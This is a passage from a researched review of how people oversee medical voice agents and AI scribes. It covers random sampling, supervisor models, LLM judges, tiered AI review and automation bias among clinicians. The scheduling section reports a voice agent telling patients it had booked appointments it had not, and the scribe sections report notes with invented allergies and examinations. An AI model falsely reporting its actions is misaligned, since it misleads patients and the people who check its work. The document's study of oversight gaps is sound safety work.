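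The recordings did reveal one kind of error. At week 1, two patients told Dora that they had floaters, which can be an early sign of a detached retina. Dora failed to capture their answers and asked again, as it was designed to do to prevent misunderstandings. Both then said no, and Dora wrongly recorded that they had no floaters. They may have taken the repeated question as a different one, or decided that the floaters weren't worth mentioning.

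The clinician could catch this because the first answer was on the recording. A report with only the final "no" would have hidden it. Transcripts can similarly hide the frustration that Michael and colleagues studied in calls from the same company. These two mistakes don't seem to have changed who needed a callback, since Dora flagged every patient the listening clinician wanted reviewed.

### Why the reviewer missed the same problems

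At the four-week hospital visit, four patients turned out to need an unexpected change in care. Three had no symptoms, but a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, showed inflammatory cells in the eye. One of the three also had a leftover lens fragment. The fourth reported double vision, which came from the eye that hadn't just been operated on. Neither Dora nor the clinician who listened to the calls had identified any of these problems.

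The reviewer and Dora both depended on what the patient noticed and said, so listening more carefully wouldn't have revealed the inflammatory cells. High agreement between them shows that Dora understood the conversation, but the patient's eye could still be unhealthy. Similarly, emergency dispatchers in Sweden and the software often missed the same cardiac arrests.

The British trial had the same weakness. Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, 11 later had an unexpected change in care, and the supervising ophthalmologist had also wanted to discharge all 11. In London, where patients usually had an in-person check four weeks after surgery, clinicians saw all 37 patients whom Dora had cleared, and eight (22%) needed a change. In Oxford, where most patients had no routine hospital follow-up, clinicians saw 39 of the 80 patients whom Dora had cleared, and three of the 80 (4%)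 needed a change. The hospitals' patients and practices differed, but part of the gap is probably due to clinicians examining a smaller share of patients in Oxford.

Missing a leftover lens fragment is more worrying than missing mild inflammation without symptoms, which often goes away by itself and which many doctors wouldn't treat. A fragment can cause lasting inflammation or raise the pressure in the eye. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a phone consultation but not the final in-person visit. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* finds that the British results justify further testing but don't show that such calls can replace ordinary visits everywhere.

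To catch problems that a call misses, a service needs information from outside that call. An examination provides this, and so can a later call if symptoms have developed by then. Patients can also report new symptoms themselves, which is why Dora tells them when to seek help. If a language model leaves out this advice after an interruption, it removes a safeguard for patients whose problems it missed.

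### How much clinician time this saves

Dora cleared 36 of the 87 patients (41%) in the Dutch phone comparison. Meinert and colleagues allowed ten minutes for a nurse's follow-up call in their cost estimates. At that rate, phoning only the other 51 patients would have saved clinicians six hours, or about four minutes for each of the 87 patients.

Dora saves less clinician time when clinicians also check the patients it clears. The table below shows the clinician time for 100 patients. It is based on the Dutch flag rate, ten-minute callbacks and the average length of Dora's calls in the British trial, 7 minutes 25 seconds. The one minute for reading a report is an assumption.

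| What clinicians do | Hours per 100 patients | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Phone everyone, without Dora | 16.7 | |
| Phone only the patients Dora flags | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Also read a report on each of the others | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Also listen to the others' recordings instead | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Listen live to every call, then phone those flagged | 22.1 | −5.5 |

Live monitoring of every call is therefore a good way to test an agent but a poor way to save time. The last row somewhat overstates the time it takes, because a clinician who is listening could take over and settle many concerns without a callback. But even if no patient needed a second call, listening to all 100 calls would take more than 12 hours and save only about four hours.

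Clinicians might also become less attentive if nearly every callback turns out to be unnecessary. The Dutch study couldn't test this, because clinicians phoned patients without seeing Dora's results. Meinert and colleagues estimated that Dora saved £35.18 in staff costs per patient at the London hospital, but they compared it with half-hour in-person appointments and left out the cost of Dora.

### In routine use

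Ufonia reported more than 165,000 patient interactions across more than 22 NHS organisations by April 2026, according to a company profile on the website AI Engineer. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of routine use, and covers two hospital trusts in 2022 and 2023. Seven of its 16 authors were at Ufonia, and two others advised the company and received equity options.

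At these hospitals, nobody listened to the calls live. Dora produced a report, and a clinician read it before discharging a patient or arranging surgery on the second eye. Patients with potential concerns got a call from a clinician within 48 hours. Trained Ufonia staff also checked at least 10% of the calls before the results reached the hospital.

Dora completed calls with 1,213 of 1,580 eligible patients and cleared 767 of them. That is 63% of completed calls but only 49% of eligible patients, because 367 patients didn't answer or didn't finish the call. Higham and colleagues give two accounts of what happened to people who never answered. In one, staff discharged most of them after checking their notes, and in the other, clinicians contacted them. The two approaches lead to very different levels of safety and savings.

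Of the 446 patients Dora flagged, 75 (16.8%) had a real concern. Among the 767 it cleared, Higham and colleagues found four who needed an unexpected change in care within two weeks, and they conclude that a clearance was right 99.5% of the time. But clinicians saw only 81 of the 767 in person over the following three months. The 99.5% mostly reflects how few patients soon came back to the same hospitals with a problem, so it can't be compared with results from patients who all had their eyes examined.

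One of the four cases was a failure of human oversight. The patient told Dora that the eye was white and painless with good vision, but asked about sensitivity to light, and Dora flagged the call. A person on Ufonia's checking team changed the result to "no concerns". The patient had a leftover lens fragment and later went to the hospital with new symptoms. Ufonia has since changed its training for checkers and is adding automated safety checks. A rule that checkers may add a flag but need a clinician's agreement to remove one would also have helped.

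In Canada, every patient still had an in-person visit the day after Dora's call. The visit took place a week after surgery and could detect iritis and raised eye pressure. Hatamnejad and colleagues report that the call had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 76.6% against this visit. That is better than the Dutch misses would suggest, perhaps because problems cause more symptoms in the first week. But only 161 of the 326 patients completed the call. An earlier study of 198 patients, *Feasibility of an artificial intelligence phone call for post-operative week 1 assessment* (Hatamnejad, Somani and colleagues, 2024), found that a third never got past the identity check, mainly because of language differences and fears of a spam call. Without the visit the next day, a clinician would have had to contact these patients some other way.

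### A voice assistant that changes doses

Some voice assistants have gone further than deciding which patients a clinician needs to see. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of one that told patients with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. It ran on an Amazon smart speaker rather than a telephone. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients at Stanford University clinics to the assistant or to ordinary care for eight weeks.

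Patients using the assistant reported their blood sugar and recent insulin use each day in a conversation of about two minutes. The assistant then applied fixed dosing rules that a clinician had chosen and approved for each patient, including the starting dose and blood sugar target. The clinician could follow the readings and change the rules through a web portal. Clinicians changed the rules for four of the 16 patients, once each.

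Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. Fewer than half of those in ordinary care reached it within the eight weeks. By the end, 13 of 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of 16 without it. The assistant adjusted doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times in ordinary care. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from more frequent changes rather than from the use of speech.

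The two groups had similar numbers of mild episodes of low blood sugar, 11 with the assistant and 10 without. Neither had a severe one. But only 16 patients used the assistant, so their true risk of a severe episode over eight weeks could plausibly be as high as one in six.

The clinician's main contribution here was approving the dosing rules before the conversations began. Nobody approved each new dose, and a misheard blood sugar reading would look like an ordinary number to a clinician checking the portal. But the rules included a maximum dose, which limits the harm from a misheard reading even if nobody notices the error. A dose below that maximum can still be too high for a patient whose blood sugar is already low.

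## How can people oversee more calls than they can hear?

When a voice agent makes thousands of calls a day, people can review a random sample or use software to choose which calls to review. A random sample shows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but it misses most individual mistakes. Software can find many more of them, but reviewers then see only the calls it flags, and it often relies on the same faulty transcript as the agent.

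Ophthalmologists could listen to every call in Dora's British trial because there were only about 200. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), each reviewer checked 10 to 15 conversations between customer service agents and simulated callers in a six-hour day. At that pace, a service with 1,000 calls a day would need 67 to 100 reviewers to check them all.

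In these unusually thorough reviews, the reviewer compared each spoken conversation with a typed version and an ideal one, marked every speech recognition error and counted how many turns the agent took to recover. Listening alone would be faster. Dora's calls lasted about seven and a half minutes on average, so 21 people could listen to 1,000 of them in a day, but they would have no time to check tool logs or patients' records.

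### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of calls is harmful and reviewers check *n* calls at random. The chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful call is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of containing one.

Reviewers who find no errors can use the same formula to work out how high the error rate might still be. They solve for the value of *p* at which a sample would contain no errors only 5% of the time, which is about 3/*n*. After 300 calls with no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, ten times the rate in this example. The table assumes the reviewing pace that Singh and colleagues report.

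| Calls checked | Days of work for one reviewer | Chance of including a harmful call, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 to 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 20 to 30 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 67 to 100 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 200 to 300 | 95% | 0.1% |

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful call when they check it. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls to about 14%.

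If a service makes 1,000 calls a day and reviewers check 300 of them, they will have checked 3,000 after ten days, enough to get a fair idea of the service's error rate. But they never check the other 70% of calls, so most patients who get harmful advice won't get a correction.

People can also check every conversation for a short time. Included Health, a healthcare company, had physicians, nurses and a pharmacist review all of its text-based assistant's clinical conversations daily for seven weeks. They found that 96% of the responses were clinically accurate and that there were no unaddressed safety risks. This is a good way to launch a system, though a later change to the model could introduce new errors.

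### Models that supervise the agent

Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients on behalf of hospitals and insurers, uses software to check calls as they happen. In its Polaris system, a main model talks to the patient while over thirty supervisor models each do a narrow job, such as looking for signs of an overdose. In the company's own account, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) explain that some supervisors guide the main model during the conversation, while others take longer and make it pause before a sensitive action. Some decide whether the case needs a person. According to Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, the agent can then transfer the patient to a nurse during the call. The company also sets limits in advance, so its agents don't diagnose, prescribe or handle mental health disorders.

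The next table shows the error rates that Mukherjee and colleagues report for the main model alone and for the full system.

| Task | Main model alone | With supervisor models |
|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a person | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Clarifying and recovering from misunderstandings | 7.8% | 2.0% |
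| Recognising medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

If these figures are right, the supervisors prevent about 99% of the main model's errors on the first four tasks. They don't improve speech recognition, which happens before they run. They can have the agent ask again when an answer looks odd, but "fifteen" looked normal in the clinic's call. Polaris also reads back names, dates and medications and records them only after the patient confirms them. That should help, though read-backs often failed to fix errors in the tests by Ray and Barres.

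Supervisors work best when they can check the conversation against information from outside it. In 0.49% of the audited conversations about scheduling, the agent told the patient it had booked an appointment when it hadn't. A checker that looked up each booking in the scheduling system reduced this to 0.13%. Other models caught the remaining cases within minutes of the call, soon enough for staff to phone the patient back.

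In April 2025, more than 95% of patient calls ran "on auto-pilot", according to the company's chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. The agent escalated 3.4% of connected calls in June and 0.77% in August, either by transferring them immediately or by marking them for review within 24 hours. For a service with 1,000 connected calls a day, that drop would reduce the number people deal with from 34 to about eight.

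Mukherjee and colleagues say that the supervisors now ask better follow-up questions and so escalate fewer calls unnecessarily. The error rate for escalation also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%. If the new rate is a share of all calls, there is still about one escalation error for every eleven escalations. A hospital would need to know how many of these errors were missed transfers, which could leave a patient in danger, and how many were unnecessary ones, which waste a few minutes of a nurse's time.

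### The pre-release test

Before release, Hippocratic AI had clinicians phone the agent and talk to it as patients would. Mukherjee and colleagues count 306,965 of these calls by 6,527 licensed US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses. The review had three tiers:

1. The clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. The company's own nurses decided whether each concern was valid and how serious it was.
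3. Physicians ruled on the complex cases.

This makes it practical to check a very large number of calls, because the more senior reviewers spend time only on calls that someone has flagged. The clinicians in the first tier could notice a misheard answer because they knew what they had said. But they had to play the patient and judge the agent at the same time, and the later tiers couldn't correct anything the first tier missed. The second tier could also dismiss a valid concern, as one of Ufonia's checkers did with the patient who had a leftover lens fragment. Clinicians also probably describe symptoms more clearly than most patients.

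The final version gave correct advice 99.58% of the time. Reviewers judged that 0.08% of its advice could have caused minor harm and found none that risked severe harm. The published confidence interval suggests that this version was tested on about 60,000 of the calls. By the 3/n rule, finding no severe errors in 60,000 calls can't rule out a rate of one in every 20,000, which would be 500 over ten million calls.

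### What the 99.9% safety score counts

Hippocratic AI reports more than ten million patient calls and a clinical safety score of 99.9% for Polaris 4, meaning that 99.9% of calls had correct advice. In the other 0.1%, the advice was wrong but reviewers judged it harmless. Over ten million calls, that comes to 10,000 calls. The company reports rates of 0.00% each for minor harm, severe harm and death, but a rate that rounds to 0.00% could still mean up to about 500 calls in each category.

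Licensed US physicians and nurses made the assessments, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe the score as covering "all connected calls". But people can't have reviewed ten million calls, which would take one reviewer more than 660,000 working days at 15 calls a day. The company has automated raters, trained on clinicians' judgements, that score every call. The clinicians may have assessed a random sample, or only calls that software had flagged. If they assessed only flagged calls, an error that the software missed would count as correct advice.

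The 99.90% score may not come from patients' calls. Mukherjee and colleagues list it alongside 99.38% for Polaris 3 and 98.75% for Polaris 2, which come from the clinicians' test calls in Hippocratic AI's preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. The company's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* gives the newer Polaris 6 the same score, next to a count of 775,000 test calls.

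An average over all calls can also hide risk in the difficult ones. The company's agents book flu vaccinations and give advice about preparing for floods, and those calls offer few chances for a dangerous mistake. A hospital that wants an agent to discuss painkillers after surgery would learn more from a score for medication calls alone.

In the same list, human clinicians were correct 81.16% of the time, with potential minor harm in 4.12% of cases. The gap would be remarkable, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many clinicians took part and whether they handled the same calls with the same information.

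Hippocratic AI also claims "zero" incidents of harm in more than 323 million patient interactions. It apparently uses "interaction" much more broadly than "call", since Mukherjee and colleagues count 115 million interactions but only a little over ten million calls. As with emergency lines, harmed patients may never connect the harm with what the agent told them, so the company would have to follow up with patients to support its claim.

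### Outside evidence and nurses' objections

All these safety figures come from Hippocratic AI. Mukherjee and colleagues cite hospital studies of the agent as outside validation, but the results they report from those studies are mostly about workload and satisfaction. At WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, patients gave the agent average ratings from 8.65 to above 9 out of 10. Patients can judge an agent's patience and politeness, but they often can't tell whether its advice was right.

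The evidence for medical AI agents is often weak. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that most relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old data or small panels of experts. Researchers assessed accuracy more consistently than safety or the effect on clinicians' work.

Nurses have objected to the way hospitals introduce such tools. Wells and Park (2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their report for the AI Now Institute, *AI Comes for Nursing*, is based partly on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real experiences, who spends much of a night shift correcting AI-written summaries and orders. One patient throws a shoe at an on-screen AI nurse that can't understand his accent.

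Nurses have criticised the health company Kaiser Permanente in particular. 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals* describes hundreds of union nurses demonstrating outside the company's San Francisco premises. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), nurses from Kaiser's call centres say that AI and workplace monitoring put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety.

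These objections are about AI in nursing generally and don't show how often Polaris or any other agent makes mistakes, but they are relevant to whether human oversight will work. A nurse who takes over a call from an agent needs time to find out what happened before the transfer, and an employer that measures nurses by speed gives them a reason not to take it.

### How software chooses calls for people

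Automated triage gives each finished call a score and sends the highest-scoring calls to reviewers. The score can come from simple signs, such as a low patient rating or a promised booking that isn't in the tool log, or from a model that reads or listens to the whole conversation.

In an invented example, 10 of a day's 1,000 calls contain a harmful error. Triage flags 8 of them, along with 30 harmless calls. Reviewers check these 38 calls and find 8 errors, whereas 38 calls picked at random would most likely contain none. But the other two errors are among the 962 calls that nobody checks. If reviewers also check 50 of those at random each day, they will find a missed error about once every ten days. After a few months, the service would have a rough estimate of how many errors its triage misses.

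Hippocratic AI measured errors in the forms its agents fill in by having reviewers recheck every field for a random 2.5% of calls. About 0.5% of the rechecked calls had at least one wrong field, usually because of speech recognition or the way the company had set up the system rather than the form-filling model. At that rate, ten million calls would include about 50,000 with a wrong field, and reviewers who checked 2.5% of all calls would correct about 1,250 of those 50,000.

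### Frustration in one word

Triage that relies on transcripts tends to miss patients who say little. Services have good reason to look for frustrated patients, who may hang up or give curt answers before they mention something important. But in Michael and colleagues' study of frustration, most patient turns in calls by Ufonia's agent were only a word or two long, so transcript-based triage could miss many of them.

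The researchers gave five AI models 714 patient turns from 30 calls, once as text and once as audio. Listeners had marked 39 of the one-word turns as frustrated. From the text, each model flagged only three or four of those 39, including three that all five flagged. Across all 714 turns, a classifier that used only word count scored 57.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

Human listeners had little trouble with short answers. In the six calls that three people labelled, all three agreed on 75% of one-word turns, compared with 79% of turns of eleven words or more. However, they could listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models got each turn by itself.

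Audio helped some models, depending on their instructions. When told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models scored 3 percentage points higher with audio than with text, though the difference could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer in the turns that these models confidently labeled not frustrated: the patient was actually frustrated in 6.9% of them with audio, compared with 13.0% with text.

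With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 one-word turns from the audio. It flagged only 4 when the researchers used one instruction for both text and audio.

Three other models did worse with audio even when told to listen for delivery. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3.5 points, and two small open models lost 8.6 and 10.6. A classifier trained on the clinical recordings matched the best of the five models overall, but it flagged none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls that the researchers added later.

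Michael and colleagues chose calls that were likely to include frustration, so their figures don't show how common it is among patients. A service that wants to use audio for triage should test its own model and instructions, especially on short answers. It should also keep checking some calls at random, because otherwise its reviewers will mostly hear patients who put their frustration into words.

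### Language models as judges

Many services could have an LLM judge score every transcript and pass the worst calls to people. Singh and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations about telecom and retail problems, and had three people score the same conversations. The measures in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The human scores in the table come from the annotator Singh and colleagues used as their reference.

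| Measure | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: irreversible actions taken only after the caller confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: confirmation requested when needed | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Telecom: goal reached after a speech recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Retail: irreversible actions taken only after the caller confirmed | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: confirmation requested when needed | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
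| Retail: goal reached after a speech recognition error | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

By Singh and colleagues' own definitions, the judges scored safety more strictly than people did, although their paper concludes the opposite. A score of 1 means that the agent always asked before it did something irreversible, such as cancelling a plan. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), which introduced these measures, also treats 1 as the ideal. So the reference annotator found that telecom agents almost always asked first, while the judges found that they usually didn't.

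If a telecom company used these judges for triage, its reviewers would probably get more false alarms than they could handle. The judges objected to about 80% of irreversible actions, while the reference annotator objected to fewer than 1%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the judges misread transfers to a person. When a customer's SIM card is locked, transferring the call is correct, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task.

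This also casts doubt on Purwar and Choudhary's conclusion, based on judges' scores alone, that safety is a persistent weakness of the agents. In telecom, much of the apparent weakness may have come from errors by the judges.

The judges were too lenient about speech errors, which is more dangerous. After a recognition error in a telecom call, the agent reached the caller's goal about 5% of the time according to the reference annotator, but 27% and 32% according to the judges. A triage system built on these judges could therefore pass many calls that failed because the agent misheard a number or name.

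The human scores also have problems. The other two annotators found that telecom agents had acted without confirmation in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on the test condition, far more than the reference annotator found. Some of the human scores for requesting confirmation were above 1, which is impossible for a share. Singh and colleagues compared average scores rather than verdicts on individual conversations, so a judge with the right average could still send reviewers the wrong calls.

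People and software judges agreed well on simpler matters, such as whether a conversation took more turns than necessary. A service could reasonably leave such scoring to software. Before letting software score safety, it would need to compare the software's scores with those of several people, call by call.

### Several tiers of models

Another approach is to have models refer difficult cases to other models before a person gets involved. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with up to three tiers of AI reviewers in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each reviewer rates the risk of a case and its own confidence, and can recommend passing the case up. The tier above can accept the case or send it back, and a final model combines the opinions. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

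The system beat other arrangements of models on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. On medical triage questions, one version answered 62.0% correctly, compared with 57.1% for the next best method. In a separate test, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. These were written cases, so the results don't show how the system would perform on phone calls, and accuracy of about 60% is too low to remove people from decisions about urgent care.

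Two of the findings could help people design oversight of voice agents. Removing the first tier harmed performance most, and the system worked better with stronger models there, so using a weak model for the first check to save money may be a mistake. Requests for a human often came when the models were highly confident, mostly because they had rated the case as high-risk. A voice agent that requests a human only when it is unsure would miss many of those cases.

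### Staying alert for rare errors

As agents improve, reviewers have to look for errors that rarely happen. If 0.1% of calls contain wrong advice, a person who checks 10 to 15 random calls a day will see one such call about every three to five months. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for rare jumps of its pointer, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Reviewing calls is more varied than watching a dial, and there is little direct evidence on how well people stay alert while overseeing voice agents. Singh and colleagues report how long each review took, but not whether reviewers' accuracy fell during the day.

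Google Research had people supervise AMIE, its conversational medical AI system, while it talked to patients. The supervisors never needed to stop a conversation for safety, which is encouraging for AMIE but doesn't show whether they would have noticed a dangerous moment.

Live monitoring is also hard to staff at this scale. At WellSpan, the agent talks to callers for an average of 850 hours a week, which Mukherjee and colleagues equate to the work of 28 full-time staff. Having one person monitor each call would therefore take about 28 people. About six might be enough if each person followed five calls at once, but they could listen to only one and would depend on transcripts or alerts for the other four. Two of a person's calls might also need help at the same moment.

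Services can test how alert their reviewers are by mixing recordings with known errors into the ordinary workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 15 of 20, the real error rate is probably about a third higher than the rate they report. The planted errors should include some that reviewers can notice only by listening, such as a misheard dose.

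## Do professionals catch mistakes in records drafted from speech?

Professionals correct many mistakes in records that software drafts from speech, but nobody knows how many they miss. Most studies measure errors in the drafts or the time the tools save. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that sign-off on clinical notes works only if reviewers are good at finding errors and actually do the review, and concludes that published research tests neither assumption.

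An ambient scribe is a tool that drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician then edits and signs it. Draft One, from the police technology company Axon, drafts an incident report from an officer's body camera audio. In both cases, the person who signs the record took part in the events, unlike someone who reviews a voice agent's calls. A doctor who heard a patient say "fifty" has some chance of noticing "fifteen" in the draft.

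### What the signer sees

A clinician typically gets a draft within about a minute of the visit ending. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a comparison in which most products then required the user to copy the note into the patient's record by hand.

Some scribes also let clinicians consult a transcript. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, repeated and missing words made the transcripts of four of the six products harder to check quickly. A transcript can contain words that nobody said, so only the audio can settle a dispute about what was said. Whether the audio still exists depends on the product and the clinic's retention rules.

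Police officers usually have a body camera recording to check a draft against. The Associated Press (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who searched for suspects with a police dog for nearly an hour. Draft One then drafted his report from the camera's audio. Gilmore would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes on the report, so replaying the whole recording to check the draft would have taken longer than writing the report himself.

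Most professionals who sign these records probably compare the draft with their memory. This works best soon after the event, and it also lets them add things the microphone didn't pick up, such as a patient's body language.

### How many drafts contain errors?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent audit in *One note in three*. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included British recordings with real doctors and actors as patients, American clinic visits, and scenarios the researchers wrote. AI models searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements.

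At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. Some were serious:

- A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
- Notes of telephone consultations described physical examinations, which can't have happened.

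The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system would have filled in. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

Such rates depend heavily on what the checker counts as an error. In a sample of the notes, the checker confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction that Fox and colleagues used, and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know what each vendor counted as an error.

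Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied notes from real visits in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5% and wrongly included or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Errors at the two highest severity levels included a wrong medication dose and an omitted discussion of a CT scan.

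If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that serious. However, the physicians rated their own notes, a median of four hours after the visit, and nobody compared the notes with recordings. The study therefore counted only errors the physicians noticed and did not measure how many they overlooked.

### How much do clinicians change?

Taylor and colleagues also had vendor data on physicians' edits to 960 of the notes. The median physician edit changed 9.0% of the words, and 14.9% of notes went into the record unchanged. These figures don't prove carelessness, since the physicians who rated drafts found no problems in 68% of them.

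The amount of editing is a poor guide to how well someone has checked a draft. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Family doctors changed 8.3% and reported more problems. The specialists were presumably rewriting for style or adding detail, which helps the patient less than correcting a single wrong dose.

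*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for 248 patients at an emergency department in Melbourne. Doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions. Of the additions, 722 (83%) contained information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out. The company that supplied the scribe is listed among the authors' affiliations.

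Doctors therefore do notice omissions, and they repaired about three per patient. They added most often to the history of the presenting illness and to the management plan. In the section for the doctor's overall impression, 95.5% of what they added was in the transcript. But Akhlaghi and colleagues didn't check the final notes for remaining errors, so it isn't clear whether the doctors repaired nearly all of the omissions or only half.

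British family doctors report correcting very different shares of their AI-generated documentation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of it, and 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of the doctors who correct little may have accurate scribes, but others may not be checking closely.

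### What remains after the signature

Clinics need to count errors in signed notes to know whether oversight works, but very few studies do this. The table groups the main results by what each study measured.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Drafts from test consultations | 31.3% had a confirmed error |
| Taylor and colleagues | Drafts from real visits, rated by the physicians who used them | 5.3% had an error that risked serious harm |
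| Akhlaghi and colleagues | Changes between draft and final note | 722 additions of information already in the transcript |
| *For the record* | Notes made by speech recognition, before and after human review | Clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% |

Only the last row measures the errors that remained after human review. Reviewers removed most of the significant errors but missed about one in eight. This is encouraging, but may not apply to ambient scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from older speech recognition to them, because a scribe also interprets the conversation. It can leave things out or invent them in fluent prose, whereas a misrecognised word often looks odd.

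Records drafted from speech still contain some odd errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a case in which the stomach medicine pantoprazole was transcribed as the Dutch word for plant care, which any reader would catch. In another case, a cardiology note included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about cancer treatment. That sentence reads normally, so catching the error required someone to remember that the cardiologist never gave the advice.

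Professionals don't catch every such error. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) describes a patient who found a diagnosis in her record that didn't belong there. Her physician hadn't meant to add it and hadn't noticed it before the note became final. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates that such errors often come to light by luck.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should measure safety after clinicians have signed the notes. Other clinicians copy from a signed note, summaries draw on it, and other AI tools may take it as input. A false allergy entry that one doctor overlooks can therefore turn up in several later documents, where it looks better supported than it is.

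### Do people trust the draft too much?

Automation bias is a plausible danger when professionals review drafted records. Raka and colleagues argue that writing a note forces doctors to work out what matters, while reading a fluent draft encourages them to accept it quickly. Medical Economics (2026) describes a UK review that included anecdotal reports of clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit, and clinicians who can't remember a visit have nothing to compare the draft with.

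Trainees may be most at risk of missing mistakes, because they have the least practice at judging whether a note is right. They also seem to save the most time. Raka and colleagues cite a study at five American academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time, while resident physicians saved 94 minutes.

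The audit by Fox and colleagues accidentally produced a hint of the same tendency. Two clinicians checked a sample of the errors that the AI models had confirmed and upheld 32 of 33. The researchers had mixed in 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those too. The rejected items may well have been real errors that fell short of a strict standard. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from this result whether the flags were accurate or the clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check.

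Planting errors in drafts can measure automation bias in the people who sign them, just as planted errors can test call reviewers. Raka and colleagues propose exercises of this kind for medical students and found no study that had measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-drafted notes. In the closest experiment, which concerned text rather than speech, Biro and co-workers (2025) planted errors in drafted replies to patients' messages and had physicians review the replies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

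### Why omissions are hard to catch

That finding is surprising, because there are good reasons to expect omissions to be harder to catch than false statements. If a note records an aspirin allergy, the doctor only has to recognise that the patient never mentioned one. To notice that a real allergy is missing, the doctor has to recall it with nothing on the screen as a reminder.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the result for messages. Someone answering a written message can reread it and see which question the draft left unanswered. A doctor signing a note after a conversation usually has only memory to check it against, so omissions may be easier to miss in notes than in the message experiment. No study has tested this directly.

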